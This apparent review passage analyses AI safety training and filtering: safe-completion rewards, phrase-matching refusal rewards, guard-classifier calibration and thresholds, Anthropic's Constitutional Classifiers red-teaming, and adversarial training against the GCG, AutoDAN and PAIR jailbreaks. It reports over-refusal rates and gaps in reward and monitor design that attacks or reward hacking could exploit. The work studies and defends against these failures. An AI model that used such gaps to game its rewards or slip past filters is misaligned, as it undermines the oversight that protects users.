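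They then put the same criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. The physicians' score rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Making responses 42% shorter had almost no effect, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. The total still adds up credit across groups, so meeting one group's criteria can offset failing another's.

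Liu and Wang restrict such trades differently. Their reward adds 1 for each hard rule that a response satisfies, and less than 1 in total for all graded qualities. Good style therefore can't make up for breaking a hard rule, but satisfying one hard rule can still make up for breaking another.

Strict conditions can also make results worse if the grader is unreliable. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider criteria that should count only if another is met, such as credit for using evidence when the facts are correct. Removing the credit entirely whenever the prerequisite failed gave an average score of 64.0 on three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for a plain weighted sum. Reducing the credit according to the probability that the prerequisite was met gave 72.6.

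This result may differ from the grouping result because the rewards combine different numbers of verdicts. In the grouping experiment, the grader gave one verdict on each whole group, but with strict prerequisites, a mistake about one criterion can cancel the credit for others.

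## Grading severity instead of safe or unsafe

When a reward is a weighted sum, a helpful answer that breaks a rule can outscore a refusal. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score graded from 0 to 1, so an answer that seriously violates the policy gets no reward, however helpful it is. OpenAI chose a graded safety score because it expected this to produce better behaviour. Reinforcement learning didn't require a graded score, since the policy-gradient identity also holds for yes-or-no rewards.

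### Judging the answer as well as the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI had trained its earlier models to decide whether a request was harmful, and then either refuse or comply in full. The paper illustrates a weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the same electrical specifications for igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained this way, fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering problem. It refused the other, which began by asking how to light the compound, because it treated that wording as a sign of bad intent.

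Dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, are common in biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be harmless but a detailed one dangerous. If a model can only comply or refuse, it must either turn away many legitimate questions or reveal some dangerous details.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The main test is now whether a response would materially lower the barrier to causing harm. For example, the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but may not give usable instructions. Intent still matters when it is clear. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it could give to someone else.

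Training starts with supervised fine-tuning. A reasoning model receives each prompt together with the relevant written policy, and its reasoning and answer become a training example from which the policy text is absent. A judge model filters out unsafe answers. The examples teach three kinds of response:

- a full answer, if the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the topic but doesn't forbid it;
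- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

GPT-5 declined to give specifications when asked the firework question. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

### What the product rewards

Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour. For each response, one reward model gives a safety score s and another a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

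$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A fully compliant response has s = 1, a severe or definite violation has s = 0, and borderline, minor violations fall in between. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering relevant alternatives. Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final response, so the model's reasoning doesn't directly affect them.

The scores in the next table are invented. The last column shows the reward if any violation reduced the safety score to zero.

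| Response to a dual-use prompt | Helpfulness | Safety | Graded reward | Yes-or-no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous specifics | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer with a borderline violation | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| General guidance within the policy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The borderline violation receives a higher reward than the safe guidance. A violation with safety score s receives a higher reward than a fully safe answer whenever the safe answer is less than s times as helpful. This is a possible incentive, not an observed failure. How much it matters depends on how helpful the safe alternatives are. If the helpfulness model gave the safe guidance a score of 0.7, the guidance would receive the higher reward.

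The product can't fall below zero, so a severe violation scores no lower than a safe answer that helps nobody. The bare refusal in the table earns only 0.05 more than the dangerous answer. If the model can earn 0.5 or more with a good redirection, it gives up much more reward by breaking the policy. This is one reason to reward refusals that include an explanation.

A yes-or-no safety score would remove the incentive to commit minor violations with certainty, but not the incentive to risk severe ones. Suppose a style of answering is always fully helpful, but is completely safe only 70% of the time and seriously violates the policy the other 30%. Its expected reward is 0.70 whether the safety score is yes-or-no or graded, which is more than the 0.50 for reliably safe guidance. Subtracting a penalty for severe violations can prevent this. With a 2-point penalty for each one, the risky style's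 expected reward would be 0.70 − 0.60, or 0.10.

During training, a graded reward still favours the mildest violation when every sampled response breaks the policy. It can also be less erratic near the boundary, where a small change in a grader's judgement would switch a yes-or-no reward between nothing and full credit. But a graded reward depends on the exact scores, whereas a yes-or-no reward only requires the grader to put each answer on the correct side of a line. If the safety model had scored the borderline answer at 0.4, the safe guidance would have received the higher reward.

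### The controlled and production comparisons

Although the training reward is graded, Yuan and colleagues measured safety with a yes-or-no label. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT traffic, two thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a grader marked each response safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. Another grader rated helpfulness from 1 to 4. A classifier labelled each prompt benign, dual-use or malicious.

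The two models in the controlled comparison had a set-up like that of OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer than the refusal-trained one on dual-use prompts. It was about as safe on benign and malicious prompts, but slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Some loss of safety is unsurprising when refusals become more informative, because a model that says almost nothing has little chance to reveal anything harmful.

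Among safe responses, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1, useful safety information scores 2, and a partial answer or helpful alternatives score 3. A model that adds an explanation or alternatives to its refusals therefore gains one or two points without fulfilling more harmful requests.

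The production comparison was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-5 Thinking was safer on all three types of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and its safe responses were more helpful. But the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the new safety training may account for only part of the improvement.

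People outside OpenAI then compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers rated each pair without seeing OpenAI's policy, so their ratings are a useful check on graders that apply it. They rated safety from 0 to 3, and scores of 2 and 3 count as safe in the table. The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties.

| Model | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
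|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, the share of responses with the worst safety rating was 33% lower for the safe-completion model. The share was 50% lower for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3. Reviewers also preferred the models with the newer training when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

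### Severity among failures

Under a yes-or-no label, a careless hint and a complete weapon recipe count as the same error. Yuan and colleagues therefore had a reasoning model rate the harmfulness of responses as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. The grader didn't see the policy. In both comparisons, the safe-completion models' unsafe responses were rated less harmful than those of the other models.

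They also tested 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some harmless ones that looked dangerous. The models in the controlled pair were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These percentages are shares of unsafe responses, so they don't show how often a model produces serious harm. Suppose a model gives 10 unsafe answers in 100, of which 4 are serious, making the serious share 40%. If retraining adds 17 minor violations and leaves the original 10 unsafe answers in place, the share falls to 15%, although users receive as many serious answers as before and more unsafe ones overall. Multiplying the failure rate by the serious share gives the proportion of all responses that are seriously harmful.

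GPT-5 Thinking also failed less often than o3 on the biological prompts, so seriously harmful answers became rarer by more than the factor of 2.9 between the two percentages. Yuan and colleagues also plot severity across all responses to the main set of prompts and find a shift towards milder categories there too.

The regression on malicious illicit prompts is harder to assess. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures are probably minor. That would make sense, because the product penalizes small violations less than large ones. But they break down severity by intent, not by topic, so their results support this explanation only indirectly.

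The same problem arises in later research on safe completions. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) changes a model's internal activations while it writes, pushing it first towards refusal and then towards constructive alternatives. The paper reports a leakage rate, which is the percentage of responses offering an alternative that are unsafe. It combines this with the frequency of alternatives to find how many responses offer a safe one. Suppose two methods both have a leakage rate of 5%, but one offers alternatives in 20% of its responses and the other in 90%. The second method gives safe alternatives in 85.5% of its responses, compared with 19% for the first, but it also gives unsafe ones in 4.5%, compared with 1%. A developer therefore needs the total rate of unsafe responses as well as either of these measures.

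### Rewarding a refusal that a program can check

*AlphaAlign*, published a month before GPT-5's release, keeps the yes-or-no approach. Zhang and colleagues tell the model to write its safety reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. A program gives a fixed reward if the tags are present, then searches the answer for any of 20 phrases. A match counts as a refusal, which raises the reward on a harmful prompt and lowers it on a harmless one.

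Zhang and colleagues call this reward verifiable, a term from training on mathematics, where a program compares the model's final answer with a known solution. A match there is strong evidence that the answer is right. Here the program checks only whether the answer contains, at any point, a phrase from a list that includes "I can't", "I am not" and "As an AI". A harmful answer containing "I can't stress enough how important the temperature is" would therefore earn the reward for a refusal, and a harmless answer beginning "I am not a lawyer, but" would receive the penalty for over-refusal.

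The program doesn't check the reasoning, so an empty reasoning section would pass the format test, and dangerous details there wouldn't lower the score. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave the reasoning unscored because they expect the model to reason well in order to reach correct decisions. If users can see the reasoning, they could still be exposed to dangerous details.

After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's attack success rate on WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial prompts, fell from 27.1% to 0.3%. The share of harmless test prompts it handled correctly also fell, from 96.3% to 93.1%, but this share rose for both 3-billion-parameter models. However, the evaluation applied the same phrase search before a separate safety classifier and considered only the final answer, so it could miss the same faults as the training reward. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explored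 more sophisticated checkers.

The instructions about safety reasoning probably contribute to these gains, because they make correct refusals more common at the start of training.

Dual-use requests are a more serious problem for this method because someone must label each prompt harmful or harmless before training. If the firework question is labeled harmful, general guidance without a refusal phrase gets no more reward than complete instructions. If it is labeled harmless, complete instructions may get the highest reward because they are the most helpful.

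This difficulty comes from using refusal as the criterion, not from the yes-or-no reward. A developer could multiply helpfulness by a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer contains prohibited detail, as in the last column of the earlier table. The model could then earn credit for a partial answer but none for a borderline violation. Yuan and colleagues' controlled experiment didn't test a model trained this way. It replaced refusal training with the whole safe-completion method, including the three response types and the credit for good refusals, so its results support the combination but don't show how much the graded safety score contributed.

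### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as GPT-5's. OpenAI has continued to measure the results with yes-or-no verdicts. Its main metric for GPT-5.6 was the share of responses that contained nothing its policy disallows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its version of this metric the safe completion rate and extends it to actions the model takes with tools. A bare refusal counts as a safe completion, so OpenAI separately measures unnecessary refusals and excessive caveats. It reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 in both respects.

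These scores come from conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly, so they don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated those rates by having the new model rewrite the last response in a broad sample of real conversations. In the same card, OpenAI traced one poor score to requests to translate disallowed text. Its policy permits such translations, so the evaluation was at fault, and training against those labels would have taught the model to over-refuse.

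For some risks, OpenAI still trains and measures refusals. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to obtain prohibited help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more readily when users are flagged as potentially high-risk, and to apply stricter limits for users under 18. Whether a response is acceptable can therefore depend on who receives it, so a severity score for the text alone would not be enough.

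Refusals can also weaken between versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of the model's biological safeguards. An early variant, tested with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening, unlike earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout.

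## Harmful-content classifiers and their thresholds

A model's refusals can fail or weaken between versions, so many developers also use a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the user's prompts or the model's responses. Most guard models are language models fine-tuned to output a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", and training minimises the cross-entropy of that verdict, averaged over all examples. In use, the software turns the logits of the two verdicts into a probability of "unsafe" and blocks the message if it exceeds a threshold.

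### One threshold, a million messages

Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful messages (its recall) and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate) would flag 900 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags would be mistakes. If its false-positive rate were 1%, it would flag 9,990 harmless messages, and only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

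The overall error rate is a poor target here because this filter makes 1,099 errors, while one that never flags anything makes only 1,000. A more useful criterion is recall at a false-positive rate acceptable for the service.

In a set of one million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, a tolerated false-positive rate of 0.1% means that only the 999 highest-scoring harmless messages exceed the threshold. Lowering the scores of the other 998,001 harmless messages improves the average loss without changing any decision, and these messages can account for most of that loss. Suppose one classifier gives every harmful message a probability of 0.9 and every harmless one 0.01, so that any threshold in between separates them perfectly. Its average cross-entropy is 0.0101, and 99% of that comes from the harmless messages. Another classifier ignores the text and gives every message the base rate, 0.001.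 It can't separate harmful messages from harmless ones, but its average loss is lower, at 0.0079.

When a classifier is often wrong, confident mistakes can account for most of the loss even if they are a minority of its answers. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) asked one model to judge images using differently worded instructions. With one wording, the loss was 1.779, of which wrong answers contributed 1.741. Another wording reduced the loss to 1.465 because each mistake added less to it on average, although the error rate rose from 29.4% to 31.0%.

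### Calibration, ranking and decisions

A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the messages given a probability of 0.8 are harmful. A developer can use calibrated probabilities to set a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a harmful message is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block any message with a probability above 1/101, or about 1%.

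Ranking quality is a separate property, usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A third property is how accurate the classifier's decisions are at the threshold in use.

The classifier that always predicts the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The other classifier in that example ranks perfectly but is miscalibrated. A high AUROC doesn't ensure useful decisions either. If 1% of harmless messages score above every harmful one and the other 99% score below all the harmful ones, the AUROC is 0.99, but the recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% is zero.

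Calibration also depends on the base rate. Developers often train on roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, which keeps a classifier from achieving a low loss by always guessing 0.001. After this training, a calibrated probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that a message is harmful. If only one message in 1,000 is harmful once the classifier is in use, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 999, or a probability of about 9%.

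### How well guard models are calibrated

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. They sorted each model's predictions into M groups by confidence, the probability given to the predicted label, and computed the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

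Here B_m is the m-th group and N is the total number of predictions. The average ECE ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% on responses, mostly because the models were overconfident.

The error also varied with the data. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. For Llama Guard 2, the ECE on responses to adversarial prompts ranged from 5.8% to 39.4%, depending on which language model wrote the responses. WildGuard classified the adversarial prompts themselves well, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its ECE on them was 34.9%.

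Liu and colleagues tried to correct the probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant fitted on separate data. This slightly reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of most models, but raised it from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, the best-calibrated model on responses. Temperature scaling doesn't change how the scores rank messages, so if a developer sets a filter's threshold to give a chosen false-positive rate, the filter flags the same messages with or without scaling.

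Newer guard models show the same separation between the three properties. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 of them, including their own LLaDA-Guard, in *Safety Reconstructed*. The table gives averages over several benchmarks for five of the models. AUPRC, a measure of ranking, averages the share of flags that are correct over all levels of recall.

| Guard model | AUPRC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | ECE | Cross-entropy |
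|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 82.8% | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 84.8% | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1% | 75.8% | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 77.3% | 35.3% | 19.8% | 0.64 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 84.9% | 8.8% | 0.33 |

Qwen3Guard ranked best but was neither the best calibrated nor the most accurate at a threshold of 0.5. Llama Guard 4 had a slightly lower ECE than Qwen3Guard but 3.5 times its cross-entropy, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. On one set of responses, ShieldGemma 2B had an AUPRC of 90.9% but an F1 of only 26.2%, so 0.5 was a poor threshold for it.

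LLaDA-Guard estimates how likely the text is under each of the two labels and uses the difference in log-likelihood as its score. Lek and colleagues argue that this makes the model account for the whole text instead of a few alarming words. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest calibration error, but neither AUPRC nor F1 at a threshold of 0.5 determines recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that ECE depends on how one groups the predictions. The paper treats ECE as secondary to cross-entropy and squared error, partly because always guessing the base rate can look well calibrated. A separate model that checks the guard's verdicts may also need calibrating. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to estimate whether a guard's verdict was correct. On unfamiliar datasets, these models still ranked verdicts well, but the best ECE was 20.6%.

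### Thresholds on new traffic

A developer can choose a threshold without calibrated probabilities by scoring a set of harmless messages and setting the threshold so that it flags, say, the top 1% of them. The false-positive rate in use then depends on how closely those messages resemble real traffic.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested detectors that look for attacks in the internal activations or gradients of four older chat models. It set their thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. One detector, MTK, then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the chat model. Setting the threshold on real prompts lowered this rate to about 5%, but it also lowered MTK's average recall on Llama-2 from 96.5% to 57.0%.

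AUROC was a poor guide to which detector to use at a false-positive rate of 1%. On Llama-3, MTK had the highest AUROC, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks on average. A simple linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.938 and caught 41.6%, the most of any internal detector. A small change in the threshold can also change recall sharply. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, MTK's recall rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

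A detector can have both a high AUROC and good recall. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), a linear detector averaged an AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. But a low false-positive rate on one set of harmless prompts may not carry over to another. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), detectors with fixed thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, but 68.6% to 98.6% of harmless requests that closely matched harmful ones.

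Verifying a very low false-positive rate also takes a lot of data. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among n harmless examples. If the true false-positive rate were above α, the chance that none of the n examples exceeded the threshold would be less than (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 59 examples when α is 5% and 2,995 when α is 0.1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) uses a minimum of 59. The calculation holds only if the examples come from the same distribution as the traffic. In one of the paper's tests, a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 18.67%.

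Recall also depends on the choice of harmful examples. A filter adds the most protection on requests that the language model would otherwise answer, and Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured recall on those requests separately. In one test, Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the 647 harmful requests. With thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, WildGuard caught 63% of the requests that Gemma refused but 47% of those it answered. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% and 4%, respectively. Standard cross-entropy gives both kinds of request the same weight. Karne raised Qwen3Guard's recall on answered requests from 24% to 89% by fine-tuning it on matched harmful and harmless examples.

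### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic developed to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model generates training examples from a constitution, which is a written list of permitted and prohibited topics. One classifier screens the prompt, and another scores the response after every token so that the software can stop the response midway.

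The training labels cover only whole responses. For a response of T tokens with label y, the output classifier's loss is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y, p_t), \qquad p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s).$$

BCE is the cross-entropy for a yes-or-no label, z_t is the classifier's logit after token t, and L_NTP is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which acts as a regulariser. As the weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, the loss shifts from counting each token's score separately, which keeps training stable, to counting the highest score so far. Using the highest score matches how the filter works, since one score above the threshold blocks the rest of the response.

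After training the two classifiers, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within set limits on false positives. This optimises the yes-or-no criterion directly, which is feasible because there are only two thresholds to set.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its harmful-content classifiers, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, covering only chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, more than 95% of attacks were blocked with this version, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The human testing covered only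 the early version, so it doesn't show how robust the classifiers were once they produced few false positives.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this design with one that judges each response together with its prompt. A linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's activations, scores every exchange. Its loss addresses a problem with labelling whole exchanges. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same innocent text, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the scores for that text towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the logits over 16 tokens, giving z̄_t, and weight the loss at each position by

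$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

With τ = 1 and averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore give low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange with almost no increase in loss, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange increases the loss sharply.

In use, a running average of the probe's scores determines which exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, go to a larger classifier. For these exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's logit. The software refuses the exchange if that score exceeds a threshold.

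The next table compares this system with three earlier designs, including Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the 2025 system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Production traffic refused | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
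| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

In about 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the final system to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. The system also takes far less compute to run than the earlier ones. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker, because it rests on a count of only one vulnerability. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

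The 0.05% figure counts all refusals, including correct ones, so if nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%. That is still 500 refusals per million exchanges. If only one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, at least 490 of those refusals would be wrong. Rates can also be much higher on borderline topics than in general traffic, as they were for the production classifier in Jordan's OR-Bench test of Claude Opus 5.

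### Losses aimed at low false-positive rates

Cross-entropy would be a sufficient training loss if a classifier could minimise it exactly. The minimiser is the true probability of harm, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, a threshold on that probability gives the highest possible recall at every false-positive rate. Real classifiers only approximate this probability, so a loss that concentrates on scores near the threshold could help.

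Giving harmful examples more weight is a common adjustment, but it doesn't target a particular false-positive rate. If the model can represent any function, multiplying the weight of harmful examples by w adds log w to every optimal logit, so the ranking stays the same, and so does recall once the developer resets the threshold. Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the model already classifies confidently and correctly. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares standard cross-entropy with weighting, focal loss and three forms of resampling for safety classifiers, on data in which 3.6% of examples are harmful. It selects among them mainly by recall and sets the threshold by F1, not by a fixed false-positive rate.

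A partial-AUC loss is more direct. Let P be the harmful examples and N_α the share α of harmless examples with the highest scores s. A typical version is

$$L = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N_\alpha|} \sum_{i \in P} \sum_{j \in N_\alpha} \max\big(0,\, 1-(s_i-s_j)\big)^2.$$

Harmless examples outside N_α contribute nothing to the loss, so the model can't reduce it by improving on easy cases. *Towards a Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Critical Applications* (2025) uses a related loss for anomaly detection. The classifier must catch every anomaly, and training concentrates on the normal examples it would then misclassify, which reduces false alarms at full recall.

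Cunningham and colleagues come closest to testing losses for safety classifiers by this criterion. They set every probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the real conversations in WildChat, then compared how many recorded attacks succeeded. The weighted loss with averaged logits did better than ordinary cross-entropy and the running-maximum losses from 2025. But it shifts weight between tokens within an exchange, whereas a partial-AUC loss would compare harmful exchanges with the highest-scoring harmless ones.

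Applying a partial-AUC loss at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be difficult. In a batch of 1,000 harmless examples, only one belongs to the top 0.1%, so the gradient would be very noisy. The highest-scoring examples labelled harmless are also the most likely to be harmful ones that an annotator mislabelled, so training would give those mistakes the most weight.

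## Adversarial training on continuous changes instead of text

Unlike filters such as Anthropic's, adversarial training changes the protected model itself, by training it on the inputs most likely to make it fail. For each harmful request, a developer defines a set of texts, such as all rewordings of the request or all versions with up to 20 extra tokens. The model meets the target criterion only if none of these texts makes it break its policy.

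Finding the worst text in such a set is slow. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to add 20 tokens, and one can't be changed gradually into another. Some developers therefore search over the vectors inside the model, where gradient methods work.

### Two nested steps

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers. Researchers had already trained older models such as BERT on slightly altered embeddings. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used the idea to protect chat models. Let x be a harmful request, h a harmful answer to it and r a refusal. Write E(x) for the embeddings of the request and δ for a set of small vectors, one added to each embedding. The inner step looks for the change that makes the harmful answer most likely:

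$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i}\; \log \pi_\theta(h \mid E(x)+\delta).$$

The outer step then adjusts the model's parameters to lower

$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid E(x)+\delta^*) + \log \pi_\theta(h \mid E(x)+\delta^*),$$

which is refusal cross-entropy plus a term that makes the harmful answer less likely. Training alternates between the two steps, so the perturbations keep up with the changing model.

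The second term has no lower limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues largely stop rewarding further decreases beyond a cut-off. To limit over-refusal, they also train on seven ordinary conversations for each harmful request. They call this method CAT. A variant, CAPO, uses the IPO preference loss and needs no ordinary conversations.

The inner step only approximates the worst case, because it takes ten gradient steps and may miss a more effective perturbation. It also searches for a perturbation that produces one fixed harmful answer, so it could overlook one that produces equally harmful text in different words.

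### Why the two sets differ

The continuous set usually contains almost none of the texts in the target set, so safety throughout the continuous set doesn't guarantee safety on those texts. For the 7-billion-parameter models, Xhonneux and colleagues set the maximum size of each change at between 5% and 7.5% of the average embedding length. If two vectors have the same length and are 5% of that length apart, their directions differ by only about 3 degrees, and the embeddings of different words are usually much further apart. The original request may therefore be the only text in the set. The method also keeps the number of tokens fixed, so the set excludes longer rewordings and added suffixes.

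Users can only enter tokens from the vocabulary, so nearly all the points in the continuous set match no possible text. Training against these points may make the model less helpful without blocking any attack that a user could type.

A larger radius doesn't solve the problem. With no limit on δ, the set would include every text of the same length, but also inputs that break every model. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit in a test, the perturbations broke all their models, including the adversarially trained ones.

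Protection against text attacks therefore has to come from generalisation. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer the first theoretical explanation. They study a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, and bound its error when an attacker alters some of those examples. The main term of the bound is proportional to

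$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4},$$

where the σ_i are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix (the factors by which it stretches its inputs in different directions) and σ_min is the smallest. For given singular values, a larger training radius ε lowers the bound. But the bound also includes a constant that doesn't shrink, and the attacker in the theorem changes the examples continuously. It therefore doesn't explain the step from continuous vectors to discrete tokens.

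### Compute, robustness and helpfulness

Xhonneux and colleagues compared their methods with R2D2, which searches for text suffixes during training. R2D2 needed 2,570 passes through the model to find one adversarial example, and CAT needed 20. One training update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT. A full run with either continuous method used at least 299 times fewer passes than one with R2D2. The saving in money appears smaller. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training a 7-billion-parameter model costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

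The next table shows the share of 40 harmful requests on which each of three text attacks succeeded. GCG adds an optimised suffix, AutoDAN evolves longer prompts, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request. The last column gives the share of simple harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
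| Zephyr-7B, before | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Mistral-7B, before | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini, before | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Models trained to withstand continuous changes also became more robust to text suffixes. The perturbations were essential, because training Gemma-2B on the same data without them lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 percentage points. Protection against rewritten requests was much less consistent, and CAT barely helped Mistral against PAIR.

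The comparison with R2D2 on PAIR is also uncertain. The paper gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 60% in a table but 40% in the text. When Dékány and colleagues tested the released Zephyr models, PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests with R2D2 and 42.5% with CAT, the reverse of the paper's ranking.

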